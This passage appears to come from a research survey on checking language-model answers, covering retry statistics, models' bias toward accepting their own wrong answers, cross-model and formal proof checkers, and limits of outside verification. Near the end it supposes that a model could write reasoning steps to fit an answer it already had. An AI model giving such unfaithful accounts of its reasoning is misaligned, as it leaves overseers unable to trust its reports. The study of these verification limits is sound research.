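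Let $R$ be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and $D$ the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Retrying raises accuracy only if the proportion of flagged answers that are wrong is greater than

$$\frac{D}{R+D} = \frac{0.746}{0.123+0.746} \approx 85.9\%.$$

The detector barely exceeded this, since 87.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have gained only 66 questions with the same number of retries. At most 16% of the wrong traces had any correct steps to build on before a false equation. For the rest, a retry meant starting again on a problem the model had just failed.

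These figures come from one weak model, so they show that repair can be the main obstacle, but not how often it is the main obstacle. A stronger model might make more isolated slips and repair more of them.

### Checks that fail in different ways

A check is most likely to miss an error when it depends on the same abilities that produced the error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When they solved a question again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Comparing the two answers would therefore catch only about a fifth of the errors, even though the model solved the question twice.

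All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own. At the lower figure, a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept about 70% of its own comparable errors.

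Using a different model as the checker helps with this problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set of answers, a difference that is zero when $s=f$. This gain was largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or its own family. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) likewise found that a checker from a different model series worked better than one of the same size from the same series.

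The second model also has to be capable enough. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't reliably find errors in solutions from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Those errors may have been hard for any model to find, so Gemini's result doesn't necessarily show a bias toward its own work.

A single model can make its checks more independent by asking a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question about an image again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differed, the model identified a visual feature that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that feature without knowing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. But the method can help only when the two answers differ,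 and the models usually repeated their errors.

Executed code avoids arithmetic slips but not mistakes in what the model tells it to calculate. A proof checker such as Lean tests every inference in a formal proof, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 doesn't rest on any reasoning trace, because experts had vetted the formal statement and several checkers accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that two of these checkers had independently written code, so a bug in one program is unlikely to have let a false step through.

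### Where outside checks stop

Many questions don't have a checker of this kind. In VeryTrace, programs could handle 80.7% of the calculation checks on AIME but only 2.8% on puzzles about family relationships, where language models had to judge nearly everything. With the Qwen reasoning model, the full method did no better on those puzzles than a simpler method in which the model questioned its own answer. Hegde's changed-question test needs a number it can change, and it worked for 71% of the school-level problems. For advice or a summary of research, the best available check may be another model, whose verdicts are also hard to test.

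Verifying the answer doesn't make the trace faithful to how the model reached it. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without showing how someone found the proof. VeryTrace tests whether the written steps support the answer, and a trace could pass even if the model wrote those steps to fit an answer it already had. Hegde's test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it compares the written procedure with what the model does on a new question. But a model could reach the predicted answer another way, and a trace that failed might still describe how the model solved the original question.
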